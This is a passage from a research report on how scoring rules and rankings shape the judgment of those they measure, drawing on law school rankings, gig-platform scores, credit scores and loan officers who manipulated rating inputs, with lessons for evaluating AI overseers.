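Now suppose the cut-off is still 2, but applicants think there is a 90% chance that it is 1.8 and a 10% chance that it is 2. Going from 1.8 to 2 takes 0.2 units of effort, and applicants think it raises their chance of passing by only 10 percentage points, so unqualified people don't try to reach 2, and they fail. People above 1.9 can reach 2 with less than 0.1 units of effort, so they do. Every decision is correct, but applicants who started between 0.9 and 1.8 put in effort to reach 1.8 and were still rejected.

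Secrecy works here only because of what applicants already believe. Suppose they thought there was a 50% chance that the cut-off was 0.5. They would then see only a 5% chance that it was 2, and qualified people between 1.9 and 1.95 would no longer raise their scores to reach it. The institution could fix this by announcing only that the cut-off is not 0.5. This partial disclosure would make every decision correct, compared with 97.5% under complete secrecy and 55% under full disclosure.

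Other results support openness. According to Cohen and colleagues, Ghalme and others showed in 2021 that an institution can make fewer errors by publishing its rule than by hiding it. In *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?*, Shao, Xie and Yang (2025) reach a similar conclusion for institutions that keep updating their rules. In their model, applicants who can't see the current rule respond to a weighted average of past ones, much as students rely on earlier admission cut-offs.

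When the rule is public, people who can't pass have no reason to change anything, so the institution sees their real features. When it is hidden, some guess wrong and change their features, so the institution learns from misleading data. In the worst cases, hiding the rule multiplies the institution's mistakes by roughly 1/(1 − γ), where γ is between 0 and 1 and is higher when applicants give more weight to older rules. At γ = 0.9, the institution makes about ten times as many mistakes.

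These results are compatible. Cohen and colleagues study an institution that makes its decisions once, and whose applicants' mistaken beliefs happen to separate the qualified from the unqualified. Shao and colleagues study an institution that has to keep learning from people whose beliefs are out of date. An employer that scores reviewers every day is more like the second institution, so hiding the metric could make it harder to learn who is good at the job.

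### How well people respond in practice

Most of these models assume that people find their best response, but many people don't. In *The Double-Edged Sword of Behavioral Responses in Strategic Classification*, Ebrahimi, Vaccaro and Naghizadeh (2024) asked 100 people to advise a family member on how to divide ten hours of preparation for a college application. A bar graph showed them how much weight an AI system gave to each part of the application.

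When two parts had similar weights, 21 of 27 participants found the best way to divide their time. When the two weights were unequal, only 5 of 24 did, and with four parts of unequal weight, only 1 of 24 did. In the unequal cases, people on average spent too little time on the part that mattered most. In the hardest version, 18 people spent time on a part that was never worth it.

Ebrahimi and colleagues show that an institution can do worse when applicants misjudge its scoring rule than when they are perfectly rational. Applicants who misjudge the rule can fall short of a cut-off they could have reached, or do more than they need to and pass by accident. The institution does worse if enough qualified applicants fall short and enough unqualified ones pass.

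People can now ask a language model how to respond to a scoring rule. Xie, Rauch and Zhang (2025), in *How Strategic Agents Respond*, simulated 1,000 people in each of five settings, including hiring, loans and law school admissions. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 advised them on how to divide their effort between features, without seeing the scoring rule. The researchers compared the results with a theoretical best response based on the rule.

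In hiring, GPT-5's advice raised the average score by 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.27 for the theoretical response. GPT-5's gain could exceed the theoretical one because the models sometimes recommended more effort than the gain was worth. All three models also came close to the theoretical response in law school admissions. For loans, their advice raised scores by at most 0.01, compared with 0.095 for the theoretical response. The models generally spread effort more evenly across features than the theoretical response did, and gave different people different advice.

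The simulated applicants followed the advice exactly, and real people might not. But if the result holds for real people, hiding a rule would often do little to stop them from adapting to it.

The simulation also shows how narrow the formal meaning of improvement is. In the public assistance setting, the theory and all three models recommended that applicants lower their income, which formally counts as improvement because it makes them eligible.

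### When the label is a human verdict

All of these models measure errors against a correct answer. Hardt and colleagues assume a true classifier that doesn't change when people adapt. In models of improvement, people can change their real qualifications, and in performative prediction, outcomes can change, but there is still a correct answer, such as whether a borrower repays or defaults.

Much of what overseers judge has no such outcome. A person decides whether a post is hateful or which of two chatbot answers is better, and that decision becomes the label, so a metric that changes how the person judges also changes the label.

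Xie and Zhang (2024), in *Automating Data Annotation under Strategic Human Agents*, examine what happens when a model supplies most of its own labels. In their main example, a college retrains its admissions model every year. Each time, it adds to the training data a few applicants whom people have labelled qualified or unqualified, and many more whom the current model has labelled.

Suppose the training data start with two qualified and two unqualified applicants. Four new applicants adapt to the current model, which labels all four as qualified, although one of them isn't. People then label two more applicants, one as qualified and one as unqualified. The share of applicants labelled qualified has risen from 50% to 70%, so the next model accepts more people.

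Xie and Zhang prove that, under their assumptions, the acceptance rate rises every round, and the model eventually accepts everyone if human labels are scarce enough. On several datasets, the acceptance rate tended toward 100% when there were 100 human labels for every 2,000 from the model. The share of applicants who are qualified can fall at the same time, because a more lenient model gives them less reason to improve.

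One remedy is to have the model assign labels in proportion to its confidence, so that an applicant with an estimated 70% chance of being qualified is labeled "qualified" 70% of the time. Xie and Zhang show that this stabilizes the process.

The drift occurs even though Xie and Zhang assume that applicants really improve and that the quality of human labelling never changes. If the human labellers adapted as well, the drift would probably be worse, because their labels limit it. If they copied the model's answer on half of their 100 cases, the college would have 50 independent labels and 2,050 from the model, which would halve the ratio that determines whether the model ends up accepting everyone.

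*A Dynamic Model of Performative Human-ML Collaboration* (Sühr, Samadi and Farronato, 2024) also models human verdicts that change. In its leading example, doctors make diagnoses with a model's help, and a company trains the next model on those diagnoses. Each new model is better than the last if the doctors improve on the model's suggestions, and worse if the doctors do worse with those suggestions than the model would alone.

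The process can settle at a point where the doctors neither improve nor worsen the model's diagnoses. If each model learns to reproduce the doctors' diagnoses perfectly, a company that measures accuracy by agreement with doctors will see a perfect score, no matter how many diagnoses are wrong.

The researchers tested part of this with 1,408 people, using puzzles with known best answers. Participants saw a model's suggestion and chose which items to pack to get the most value within a weight limit. They improved on suggestions of many levels of quality. But they sometimes submitted a worse answer than the model's, even though the two were easy to compare. Paying them for better answers didn't help.

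The researchers estimated from these results that repeated retraining would settle at about 92% of the best possible value. They could calculate this only because they knew the best answers. A company that trains models on doctors' diagnoses doesn't know them, so it can't tell whether its models are improving or getting worse unless it pays for independent checks, such as having outside experts confirm the diagnoses or following up with patients.

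## What did published rankings do to the judgment of those who were ranked?

In models of strategic classification, people can adapt to a scoring rule without changing their minds about what is good. For example, someone may buy books to impress an admissions office while knowing that nobody will read them. Sociologists who study rankings have asked whether rankings also change what people think is good. Their most detailed evidence comes from American law schools, which the magazine *U.S. News & World Report* has ranked every year since 1990.

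Law school staff resemble AI overseers more than borrowers do, because many of them judge other people and their judgments affect the ranking. An admissions officer decides which applicants show promise, and U.S. News ranks the school partly on the test scores of those who enroll.

### How the ranking took hold

The sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder studied law schools when long-serving staff could still remember working without the U.S. News ranking. Their 2016 book, *Engines of Anxiety* (Russell Sage Foundation), draws on observation and more than 200 in-depth interviews with students, deans and other administrators. The interviews are good evidence of how people understood the ranking and responded to it, but weaker evidence of how large its effects were, because U.S. News ranked nearly every accredited school, leaving no obvious comparison group.

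In "Rankings and Reactivity" (2007), Espeland and Sauder describe two mechanisms. One is the self-fulfilling prophecy, in which people respond to a ranking in ways that make it come true. For years, 40% of a law school's score came from surveys in which academics, lawyers and judges rated the schools. Few of them knew much about most of the nearly 200 schools, so some relied on earlier rankings. A school that dropped in the rankings by mistake could therefore get a worse reputation, which would lower its next score.

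A ranking mistake fades quickly if it affects only later survey ratings, but it can last if applicants and donors also respond to it. Suppose a mistake lowers a school's overall score by 10 points, and survey ratings, which make up 40% of that score, change by half as much as the previous year's overall score. The next year, the school is still down by 40% × 50% × 10, or 2 points, and the year after by only 0.4. If applicants and donors also turn away from the school, and 80% of the loss carries over each year, the school is still down by more than 3 points after five years, and by then its students may really have lower test scores.

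The survey respondents changed their stated beliefs about quality, although many had no firm opinion to begin with. The applicants changed their behavior, perhaps only because they expected employers to care about rank.

The other mechanism is commensuration, which means turning different qualities into amounts on a single scale. In *Value Capture*, the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen (2024) recounts Espeland and Sauder's findings that some law schools used to concentrate on academic research and others on corporate careers or serving the local community, and that applicants had to think about which they wanted. On a single scale, a school that excels at something the formula leaves out just looks worse than its rivals.

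Nguyen takes an older example from the historian Theodore Porter. The English once measured land in hides. A hide was enough land to support an average family, so it was smaller in a fertile valley than in poor country. Only people with local knowledge could say how large a hide was. Acres are much easier for a distant official to administer, but a ruler who gives every soldier ten acres will give some of them a good farm and others very little.

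Ranking on a single scale has an effect beyond the information it conveys. In "Salience in Quality Disclosure" (2013), the economists Michael Luca and Jonathan Smith studied U.S. News's rankings of undergraduate colleges. When the magazine printed colleges in rank order, a rise of one place increased applications by about 1%. When it listed them alphabetically, with the data readers needed to work out the order, rank had no effect on applications. This is strong evidence that rankings change behavior, but it doesn't establish what applicants thought a good college was.

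### Money, work and gaming

Espeland and Sauder found three kinds of effect inside law schools. The first was on resources. Schools put more scholarship money into attracting applicants with high scores on the LSAT, the law school admission test, which left less for students who needed help with the fees. This changed the schools' behavior, but a dean could go along with it while still believing that the poorer students deserved the money, because a school that fell in the ranking soon lost donations and applicants.

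The ranking also changed the work people did. Because it counted employment rates, career advisers spent more time tracking down graduates to find out whether they had jobs, and less time advising students.

Admissions officers had to think about the median LSAT score, the score of the student in the middle of the class. If a school wants a median of 165, an applicant with 164 hurts the median as much as one with 150. An officer then has a reason to turn down an outstanding applicant with 164 and admit a mediocre one with 165. The officer may know which applicant is better, but has less reason to read the rest of the file. An officer who stops reading it will eventually not know which applicant is better. Espeland and Sauder's interviews establish the pressure on admissions decisions, but they did not test whether officers became worse at recognizing promise.

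The third effect was gaming the ranking. Some schools moved students with low scores into part-time programs, which the ranking left out at the time. The University of Illinois published false admissions data, and the American Bar Association fined its law school $250,000 for it in 2012. Like the cheating on Amazon's KiroRank, this gaming is not evidence that anyone's beliefs changed.

Rankings can do damage by changing behavior alone. According to the Russell Sage Foundation, law schools became more alike as they competed for rank, and less accessible to non-traditional students. Suppose five schools each have a 30% chance of overlooking a talented applicant with an unusual record. If they judge independently, all five will overlook the applicant 0.24% of the time, but if they all rely on the same LSAT cut-off, and it has the same 30% chance of excluding the applicant, all five will do so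 30% of the time. These are correlated errors again, and they can arise even if every admissions officer privately thinks the cut-off is foolish.

### How schools came to police themselves

In "The Discipline of Rankings" (2009), Sauder and Espeland ask why law schools didn't manage to keep rankings from affecting their everyday work. Organizations often comply with outside demands on paper and carry on as before, which sociologists call decoupling. For a law school, that might have meant assigning one administrator to the ranking and leaving everyone else alone.

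They draw on the philosopher Michel Foucault, who described how people under constant observation begin to supervise themselves. U.S. News didn't need inspectors in law schools because students, alumni, trustees and employers all saw the new ranking each year, and a dean had to explain any fall. Administrators therefore watched their own figures and considered how a decision would affect those figures before making it. The ranking also compared every school with every other, so a school that was deliberately different appeared to be falling short.

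Sauder and Espeland argue that people became absorbed in the ranking for three reasons. It made them anxious. It appealed to administrators who thought they could manipulate it, and who had to learn its formula in detail to try. And critics who resisted it by arguing about how U.S. News should measure a good school still spent their time on its measurements.

Sauder and Espeland call this internalization, but they use the word more broadly than this report does. They include a dean who despises the ranking but plans around it without being told to. Internalization in the narrower sense requires a dean to apply the ranking's standard even when no score is at stake, and law school deans always had a score at stake. The 2009 paper is therefore good evidence that people policed their own behavior, but much weaker evidence that they came to agree with the ranking.

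Some evidence points the other way. In *How Law School Rankings Change Legal Education*, a review of *Engines of Anxiety* for the American Association of University Professors, a law professor reports rarely hearing colleagues express "anything but antipathy" about the ranking's validity or usefulness. But the professor also describes their relief, pride, embarrassment and anxiety whenever a new ranking came out, which suggests that people can care a great deal about a ranking they don't believe in.

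### Value capture

Nguyen thinks that metrics often go further and change what people want, which he calls value capture. By his definition, a person or group has values that are rich, subtle or still forming. Their setting presents a simplified version of those values, usually as a number, and this version, unmodified, comes to dominate their reasoning in that part of life.

Nguyen begins with a couple who went on holiday to Europe with a relative of his. The couple turned down the opera because it involved too few steps, and cancelled dinners when their Fitbits showed they had not reached their daily target. Nguyen guesses that they followed the step count because it was clearer than anything else they had to consider, and that they never decided steps mattered more than art or friendship.

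Many uses of metrics fall outside the definition. Someone who wants to feel healthier can adopt a step target for a few months, then ask whether they feel better and drop the target if they don't. Nguyen calls this the controlled use of a proxy. The person still judges the target by their fuller idea of health.

He also distinguishes two degrees of capture. In wholesale capture, people describe their values differently from before, like someone who took up a career for joy and now says it is about money. In application capture, people describe their values in the same words but use the metric to decide whether they are living up to them. For example, an academic might sincerely say they care about truth and understanding but judge each of their articles by its citations.

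Application capture would be easy to miss in an overseer. A content moderator could still say that the job is to protect users while judging each day by how fast their average time was. An interviewer who asked only about the job's purpose would find nothing wrong. Similarly, the law professors' antipathy toward the ranking doesn't settle whether it captured them, because they might scorn it in conversation and still use it to judge a job candidate.

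Nguyen argues that people adopt metrics they could simply put up with partly because of cognitive fluency, the ease with which people take in information. Psychologists have found that people are more inclined to believe a claim if it is familiar or printed in a legible font. Numbers are familiar to everyone, so a rank may seem more credible than a vague sense that a school would suit you. A standard metric also makes decisions easy to justify to other people, who already understand it.

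Nguyen's case that capture is harmful rests mainly on how well people's values fit their lives. When he took up rock climbing, he tried to move up the standard difficulty scale and was miserable. He flourished once he began looking for elegant climbs and doing them with as much control as he could. He argues that people who take a metric as given lose the chance to make this kind of adjustment. Institutions can't let everyone adjust a metric, because it would then no longer allow comparisons.

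That argument is about flourishing, but oversight needs accurate verdicts. Nguyen notes that captured people can be wholehearted and energetic. Adopting the metric might therefore make a reviewer happier but also more likely to miss errors, and a manager could not rely on low morale as a warning.

His book *The Score*, published in January 2026, takes the argument to a wider audience. In it he tries to explain why scoring systems bring so much joy in games but drain the life out of everything in institutions (University of Utah, 2026). Part of his answer, given in an interview with Audible (*Once you know “The Score,” you’ll see it everywhere*), is that people stop choosing their own scoring systems and let large institutions set them.

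### Capture or compliance?

People can also comply outwardly and keep their own view. Nguyen accepts that some of the people in Espeland and Sauder's study, the law school administrators, may have responded to perverse incentives by following the ranking without changing their values. His clear case of capture is the prospective students. Some were thinking of employers, who also look at rankings, but most seemed to care about rank directly and assumed the aim was to get into the "best" school on the list. Espeland and Sauder also found that applicants treated the rank of the schools they could get into as a reflection of their own ability.

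Prior experience could explain the difference between the two groups. Administrators had spent years forming a view of legal education before the ranking could affect it. Most applicants were new to the subject and used the ranking as a shortcut to a view, which Nguyen also counts as capture. If the same holds for AI oversight, experienced reviewers who start to work under a metric are at less risk than recruits who have never worked without one. No study of law schools tested this explanation directly, and applicants also differ from administrators in age and in what they stand to gain.

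Evidence of capture would be stronger if no rewards depended on the ranking. Nguyen cites the anthropologist Sally Engle Merry's account of the Human Development Index, a United Nations ranking of countries by quality of life. Its makers published it with a long report in which they called the ranking a gross oversimplification. Governments largely ignored the report and became deeply invested in their rank, although no concrete reward depended on it. This looks more like capture than the law school case does. But governments also care about their reputations, and a minister can want a better rank for the headlines without believing that it measures quality of life.

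Nguyen uses himself as another example in an interview excerpted in Daily Nous' *Value Capture in Philosophy* (2026). He says he went into philosophy because he loved big, strange questions, and learned in graduate school that the profession ranks its journals and departments. He became obsessed with moving up, and wrote technical papers that bored him because prestigious journals published that kind of work. Then he asked himself why he had given up better-paid careers to write philosophy he hated.

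The story supports both accounts. The ranking came to determine what he wrote and shaped how he thought of his goals. But his boredom suggests that his older standard had survived, and he later used it to reject the ranking. This kind of capture is reversible, at least for someone who had other values first and a reason to stop and reflect.

As with overseers, judgments on unscored cases would help settle the question. Admissions officers could assess applicants to a fictional school that no magazine ranks. If capture had occurred, those who had worked under a ranking would favor high test scores more than those who hadn't. The law school research includes no such test, so it leaves open how often people were captured.

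### What happened when law schools left

In November 2022, Yale Law School announced that it would stop giving data to U.S. News for the ranking. Its dean, Heather Gerken, called the rankings "profoundly flawed" and said they discouraged schools from supporting public-interest careers and need-based aid. Harvard followed the same day, and within a few months more than 40 schools had joined them. Others, including Chicago and Cornell, continued to supply data.

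The departures are some of the best evidence for the compliance account. After more than 30 years of rankings, these deans could still say what they thought a law school was for and how the formula conflicted with it, even though they had complied for most of that time. But Yale had come first in every annual ranking, so it risked less by leaving than almost any other school, and its dean's views may not be typical.

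U.S. News continued to rank the schools that left, using data that the American Bar Association requires law schools to publish. It also changed its formula. The surveys of academics, lawyers and judges fell from 40% of the score to 25%, and entrants' test scores and college grades fell from 20% to 9%. The weight on employment ten months after graduation rose from 14% to 33%, and the weight on passing the bar exam rose from 3% to 25%. Graduates on fellowships funded by their school, often in public-interest work, now counted fully as employed. In the first ranking under the new formula, in May 2023, Yale and Stanford tied for first place.

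The schools therefore got a metric closer to what they said they valued, but they still had to worry about how they scored on it. A school can raise its bar results, which the new metric counts, by teaching better or by admitting fewer people who might fail. The withdrawal also doesn't show what schools would do without a ranking, because they were all still ranked.

Medical schools that withdrew soon afterward had more effect, because U.S. News had no comparable public source for much of their data. In 2024 it replaced the medical schools' numbered ranks with broad tiers and did not rank schools that had supplied no data. People who object to a metric have more power over it if they control the data used to calculate it.

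### When the formula is secret

U.S. News publishes its weights, so schools know exactly what to aim for. A platform that matches freelancers with clients kept its weights secret. Hatim Rahman studied the platform for over three years for *The Invisible Cage* (2021), using interviews, archival data and observation as a registered user.

The platform had a good reason to hide its formula. Under its old system, nearly every freelancer had close to five stars, partly because the ratings were easy to game, so clients learned very little from them. The platform then introduced an algorithm that scored freelancers by secret criteria. Rahman's own summary of the research, *Opaque algorithms are creating an invisible cage for platform workers* (Marxist Sociology Blog, 2021), reports that some freelancers' scores fell at the end of a project in which they could see nothing wrong, while others' rose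 or stayed the same. Freelancers had no way to appeal or get an explanation, and those who thought they had worked out the formula found that it had changed, or that it seemed to treat other people differently. One of the most highly rated freelancers asked, "how are you supposed to improve?" and compared the score to a grade based on unknown criteria.

Because the criteria were secret, freelancers couldn't aim at them, but they still reacted to changes in their score because it affected which clients they could reach. Some experimented to see what would raise it, while others limited what they did on the platform to protect it. Their response depended on how successful they were, how much they relied on the platform for work, and whether their score had dropped. Freelancers who relied on the platform and had seen their score fall tried to move clients off it, although the platform could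 suspend them for doing so. Those who relied on it less looked for work in other ways.

Rahman calls this an invisible cage, meaning control in which people can't predict the criteria for success or when they will change. His findings concern the freelancers' behavior. The freelancers could hardly adopt a standard they didn't know, so secrecy may protect people from internalization, but it also kept them from learning from the score. In the formal models of hidden rules, secrecy helps when people hold convenient beliefs about the rule, but these freelancers had no stable beliefs about it.

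An employer who scored AI overseers by a secret formula might see the same two responses. Reviewers who experimented would add noise to their verdicts, since they might reject an output partly to see what happened to their score. Withdrawing could be worse, because the safest way to protect an unexplained score is to avoid difficult cases. Rated workers do choose their cases when they can. In a separate study reported by Kellogg Insight, Cameron and Rahman found that gig workers took steps to identify and avoid bad customers.

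### The case for rankings

According to Nguyen, before the law school ranking, students read about schools' missions, visited, talked to people, and often did some soul-searching. That worked best for students who could afford to visit and knew lawyers to talk to. A ranking is cheap, and an applicant with no graduates in the family can read it as easily as a judge's child can. Porter similarly argues that people with little shared background can use numbers because numbers carry less context than a written assessment.

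Metrics can also check insiders' prejudices. An interviewer who selects people for "fit" may be selecting people like themselves, but when an applicant from an unknown college has a high test score, the interviewer needs a reason to reject them. Someone who manages AI reviewers without any record of their errors might also promote the ones they get on with. This defense of metrics is strongest where the metric measures something insiders were ignoring. The law school ranking is a poor example because competition for rank made schools less accessible to non-traditional students.

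Espeland and Sauder recommend that people rely on several measures, especially qualitative ones, rather than a single ranking. When the measures give conflicting results, people need a standard of their own to decide which matters more in the case at hand. Nguyen gives the example of a student who wants to become an activist for immigration reform. The student knows that a highly ranked school would bring influence, and looks for one that ranks well enough and also teaches the work, even if that means turning down a higher-ranked school.

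## What did credit scores do to borrowers and to lenders' own judgment?

The law school research couldn't establish whether rankings made anyone's judgment worse, partly because people disagree about which school is best. Lending decisions are easier to check. Borrowers either repay or default, so researchers can measure whether a lender's decisions got worse when the metric or the rewards changed.

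A credit score predicts whether someone will fall behind on their debts. Borrowers try to raise their scores, much as law schools tried to raise their rank. Loan officers are more like AI overseers, because they judge applicants with the help of a score, and their employers often measure their performance too.

### How borrowers raise their scores

*Credit Where None is Due?* (Avery, Brevoort and Canner, 2010) uses a model that Federal Reserve staff built to imitate commercial credit scores. The model predicts whether a person will fall at least 90 days behind on an account in the next 18 months. It uses summaries of the person's credit record, such as the age of their oldest account and how many times they have fallen seriously behind on payments.

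People can raise their credit scores without becoming safer borrowers by "piggybacking" on someone else's account. Americans with a credit card can add another person to the account as an authorized user, who may spend on the card but isn't liable for the debt. The account's whole history then appears on that person's credit record. Around 2007, companies began selling this as a service, in which customers pay a fee to be added to a stranger's old, well-kept account. The customers never receive a card or the account number.

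To see how much piggybacking could help, Avery and colleagues added a card to each of 232,467 credit records. The card had been opened in 1987 and had a $15,000 limit and a perfect payment history. Scores rose by an average of 6.9 points on a scale from 0 to 100, and by 22.4 points for people whose oldest account was less than two years old. More than a quarter of subprime borrowers, those with the weakest scores, moved up to the next category. These are upper estimates, because the researchers chose an unusually good account. Even this account did little for subprime borrowers with two or more recent delinquencies, of whom only 7.9% moved up.

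Removing authorized-user accounts from the scores would stop piggybacking, but when the researchers rebuilt the model without these accounts, it predicted defaults slightly less well. Lenders report them because of a 1975 rule that helped married women benefit from accounts in their husbands' names, and credit records generally don't distinguish a spouse from a paying stranger. The company behind the widely used FICO score chose to give authorized-user accounts less weight. ProSight, a banking-industry group, still says piggybacking causes losses and helps fraudsters build "synthetic identities", or borrowers who don't exist.

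Credit-builder loans look more like a route to real improvement. At St. Louis Community Credit Union, the customer pays about $54 a month for a year, and after each payment the credit union releases $50 of it from a restricted account. The customer never receives money in advance, but credit bureaus record the payments as repayments on an ordinary loan.

Burke, Jamison and colleagues (2022), in *Credit Building or Credit Crumbling?*, studied more than 1,500 credit union members who were interested in a credit-builder loan. Staff told a randomly chosen group that they had to complete an online personal finance course before getting the loan. Only six people started the course, and the requirement discouraged many others from taking out the loan. Within 18 months, 12% of this group had taken one out, compared with 30% of the rest.

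On average, the loan had no effect on credit scores. After six months, it had raised scores by an estimated 15 points for the third of people with the least existing installment borrowing and lowered them by an estimated 17 points for the third with the most, who fell behind on other debts. People who took out the loan improved by 11 points more than those who could have but didn't. Because the loan had no average effect, Burke and colleagues conclude that it attracted people whose scores were already going to rise. A credit union that tracked only its customers' scores would probably have thought the loan worked.

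An earlier version of *Credit Building or Credit Crumbling?* also found suggestive evidence that these loans sometimes make scores worse at predicting default. A loan officer can't tell from a high score whether the applicant earned it through years of repayments or paid to use a stranger's credit history, and needs other information to find out.

### Hard and soft information

Economists distinguish hard information, such as a credit score or a salary certificate, from soft information, which an outsider can't easily verify. A loan officer might sense that an applicant is about to lose their job, or suspect that an appraiser has inflated the value of a house.

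Soft information seems to be useful. *Making Sense of Soft Information*, a study of credit union lending, found that loans with more soft information on file were less likely to go bad. But officers may write more about customers they know well, so this doesn't prove that the information improved decisions.

Banks also have good reason to distrust loan officers' judgment. An officer can cite a favorable impression to help a friend or to justify a loan that earns a bonus. In *Do Loan Officers' Incentives Lead to Lax Lending Standards?*, Agarwal and Ben-David (2013) studied a large bank that moved some of its small-business loan officers from a fixed salary to pay based on loan volume. Those officers approved loans at a 31% higher rate, and their loans were 15% larger and 28% more likely to default. This was partly because of how they used their discretion. An obvious remedy is to let a formula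 decide instead.

### What happened when a formula decided

*Loan Officer Incentives and the Limits of Hard Information* (Berg, Puri and Rocholl, 2013) studied a major European bank that had done this for consumer loans. It examined all 242,011 applications that the bank's 5,634 loan officers handled between May 2008 and June 2010.

An officer entered an applicant's details, and software combined them into a rating from 1 (best) to 24 (worst). The system rejected any application rated worse than a cut-off. Officers couldn't override the rejection or add soft information, but they could change the details and ask for a new rating.

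The bank paid officers a bonus of up to a quarter of their salary, based on how much they lent and on what terms, but not on whether borrowers repaid. Getting an application accepted was worth about 20 times as much to the officer as improving an accepted applicant's rating by one step. Managers also ranked officers at least once a week.

Officers requested an average of 1.83 ratings per application. The bank's official systems kept only the last one, but a little-used risk management system kept them all, generally without the officers' knowledge. In its records, 20% of attempts produced a failing rating, but only 13% of applications still had one after the final attempt.

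Many second attempts were presumably honest corrections, since even applicants with the best possible rating averaged about 1.5 attempts. But the average jumped at the cut-off, which was 14 in 2008. That year, applications first rated 14 averaged 2.09 attempts, and those first rated 15 averaged 3.23.

In January 2009 the bank tightened the cut-off to 11 because of the financial crisis but left officers' sales targets unchanged. The jump in the number of attempts moved to the new cut-off. Applications first rated 12, which had previously passed, now failed, and the average number of attempts on them rose from 1.93 to 2.76. The average barely changed for applications first rated 11 or better, which passed under both rules, and mostly fell for those rated 15 or worse, because they were now further from passing. The officers behaved much as best-response models predict, putting their effort where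 it could change the outcome.

Berg and colleagues describe one loan of €4,000 that an officer processed on the afternoon of May 4, 2009. The officer made five attempts:

| Time | Recorded debts | Monthly income | Rating | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4:03:24 | €23,000 | €1,900 | 12 | System rejects |
| 4:14:28 | €23,000 | €1,950 | 12 | System rejects |
| 4:15:00 | €10,000 | €1,950 | 11 | Passes, but officer rejects |
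| 4:15:31 | €19,000 | €1,950 | 12 | System rejects |
| 4:16:23 | €10,000 | €1,950 | 11 | Officer accepts |

The officer seems to have had second thoughts at 4:15, when they withdrew a version that passed and entered debts of €19,000. When that version failed, they went back to €10,000 and booked the loan. The bank's official systems recorded only the last version, so a colleague who reviewed the loan there would have seen an applicant with modest debts who met the standard.

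Understating a borrower's debts was also safer for an officer than overstating their income. The bank kept documents such as salary certificates and later checked a random sample of them, so an officer who invented income needed matching paperwork. An officer could understate debts simply by leaving some out.

The researchers used defaults to test whether manipulation was common, since one suspicious loan couldn't show that. If officers were correcting honest mistakes, extra attempts shouldn't predict default. But after accounting for differences between customers, loans and officers, a one-standard-deviation increase in the number of attempts (about 1.6 more) was associated with a 10 to 15% higher default rate. Default rates were also higher when officers made their attempts quickly and when they reduced an applicant's recorded debts or costs.

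Extra attempts clearly predicted default only at the cut-off. After the change, 10.1% of loans rated 11 defaulted within a year if the officer had made more than two attempts, compared with 7.8% of the others. For loans rated 9, there was almost no difference. Even if every officer was honest, people with complicated finances might need more corrections and also default more often, but then extra attempts should predict default at every rating.

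These figures come from the 2013 working paper. The published version, *Loan Officer Incentives, Internal Rating Models, and Default Rates* (2020), reports the same central finding from "almost a quarter million" applications. It adds that manipulation was widespread, that low-performing officers manipulated more toward the end of the year, and that the incentives reduced the bank's return on equity by 1.5 percentage points.

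Under the formula, the officers could no longer make the decision, but they still controlled the information entered into it. Someone who checks an AI system may have the same control. For example, an engineer might reword the description of a risky change until the change passes an automated safety check. The engineer could understand the risk, just as the loan officer probably understood the debts.

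### Information that investors couldn't see

Lenders can also stop using what they know about borrowers because the buyers of their loans can't see it. Before the financial crisis, American lenders sold more and more of their subprime mortgages to investors, who could see a borrower's credit score but not a loan officer's impressions. Rajan, Seru and Vig (2009) argue in *The Failure of Models That Predict Failure* that this gave lenders less reason to collect such soft information.

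Suppose it costs a lender $200 to investigate an applicant, and one applicant in ten has a hidden problem that would lead to a $20,000 loss. Investigating every applicant saves an average of $2,000 per applicant, so a lender that keeps its loans should do it. A lender that sells a loan passes the loss on to the investor. If it expects to sell more than 90% of its loans, its own average saving falls below $200, and investigating costs it more than it saves.

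The researchers tested this on subprime mortgages issued from 1997 to 2006 and sold to investors. Credit scores and the size of the loan relative to the home's value explained 3% of the variation in interest rates in 1997 and almost 50% by 2006. Borrowers with the same score also came to pay more similar rates, especially those with low scores, for whom soft information matters most.

Rajan and colleagues fitted a model to loans from 1997 to 2000 and used it to predict defaults on later ones. It predicted too few defaults, and its errors grew as lenders sold more of their loans. This is evidence against the idea that lenders relied more on scores simply because they had learned to use them better, since models based on scores should then have continued to work.

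For example, 100 applicants might have the same credit score, and 20 of them would default if they got loans. Loan officers interview everyone and turn away 12 of those 20, so the lender makes 88 loans and 8 default. A model fitted to these loans predicts a 9% default rate for that score. If the officers then stop interviewing and approve everyone with that score, 20% default. The model's prediction was accurate only because the officers had screened applicants, which its data didn't record.

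Two further results support this explanation. The errors were largest for borrowers with low scores and small down payments, and smaller for those who had fully documented their income and assets, which left less for an officer to find out. The researchers also fitted a model to some of the early low-documentation loans and tested it on loans from 1999 and 2000. Its errors on those loans averaged about zero, and it failed only after lenders' behavior had changed.

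Falling house prices also caused defaults, but the model predicted too few defaults even for loans made from 2001 to 2004, when house prices were still rising. When the researchers accounted for changes in house prices and kept refitting the model to recent data, about half of the error remained.

The 2009 draft emphasizes that lenders stopped collecting soft information. The version that Rajan and colleagues published in 2015 emphasizes that lenders ignored anything they didn't have to report to investors, even when it implied that a borrower was riskier. Interest rates reflect only the information lenders used, so the data don't show how often loan officers failed to collect information and how often they had it but ignored it.

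An AI system's error rate, like the default model's, can look low because people have been filtering out difficult cases before the system sees them. If an employer cites that rate as a reason to spend less on human checks, the rate may rise once the checks stop.

### Can pay change how risky a loan looks?

The officer who cut €13,000 from an applicant's debts probably didn't believe the new figure. *Incentivizing Calculated Risk-Taking*, by Cole, Kanz and Klapper, reports an experiment in India that tested whether pay can also affect loan officers' own assessments. The officers came from several commercial banks and typically had ten years' experience. The main analysis covers 206 officers and 14,369 decisions.

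In each session, an officer reviewed six real applications for small-business loans. The lender had already processed them, so the researchers knew which borrowers had repaid. The officers didn't know which of the six were bad, or how many. They rated each applicant's risk and then approved or declined the loan.

The researchers randomly varied the officers' pay scheme from session to session. The baseline scheme paid 20 rupees for approving a loan that performed, nothing for approving one that defaulted, and 10 rupees for declining. Another scheme paid a bonus for every approval, good or bad. A third rewarded good approvals and penalized bad ones.

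Officers approved about 8 percentage points more loans when they earned a bonus for every approval than under the baseline, and many of the extra loans were bad. They also gave applicants better risk ratings, by up to 0.16 standard deviations, enough to move an average application to about the 56th percentile. The researchers had reminded the officers that the ratings didn't affect their pay and that the staff running the experiment never reviewed the ratings. A 2012 draft of *Incentivizing Calculated Risk-Taking* reports that ratings rose by up to 0.3 standard deviations under schemes that paid 50 or 100 rupees for each approved loan that performed, with no penalty for defaults.

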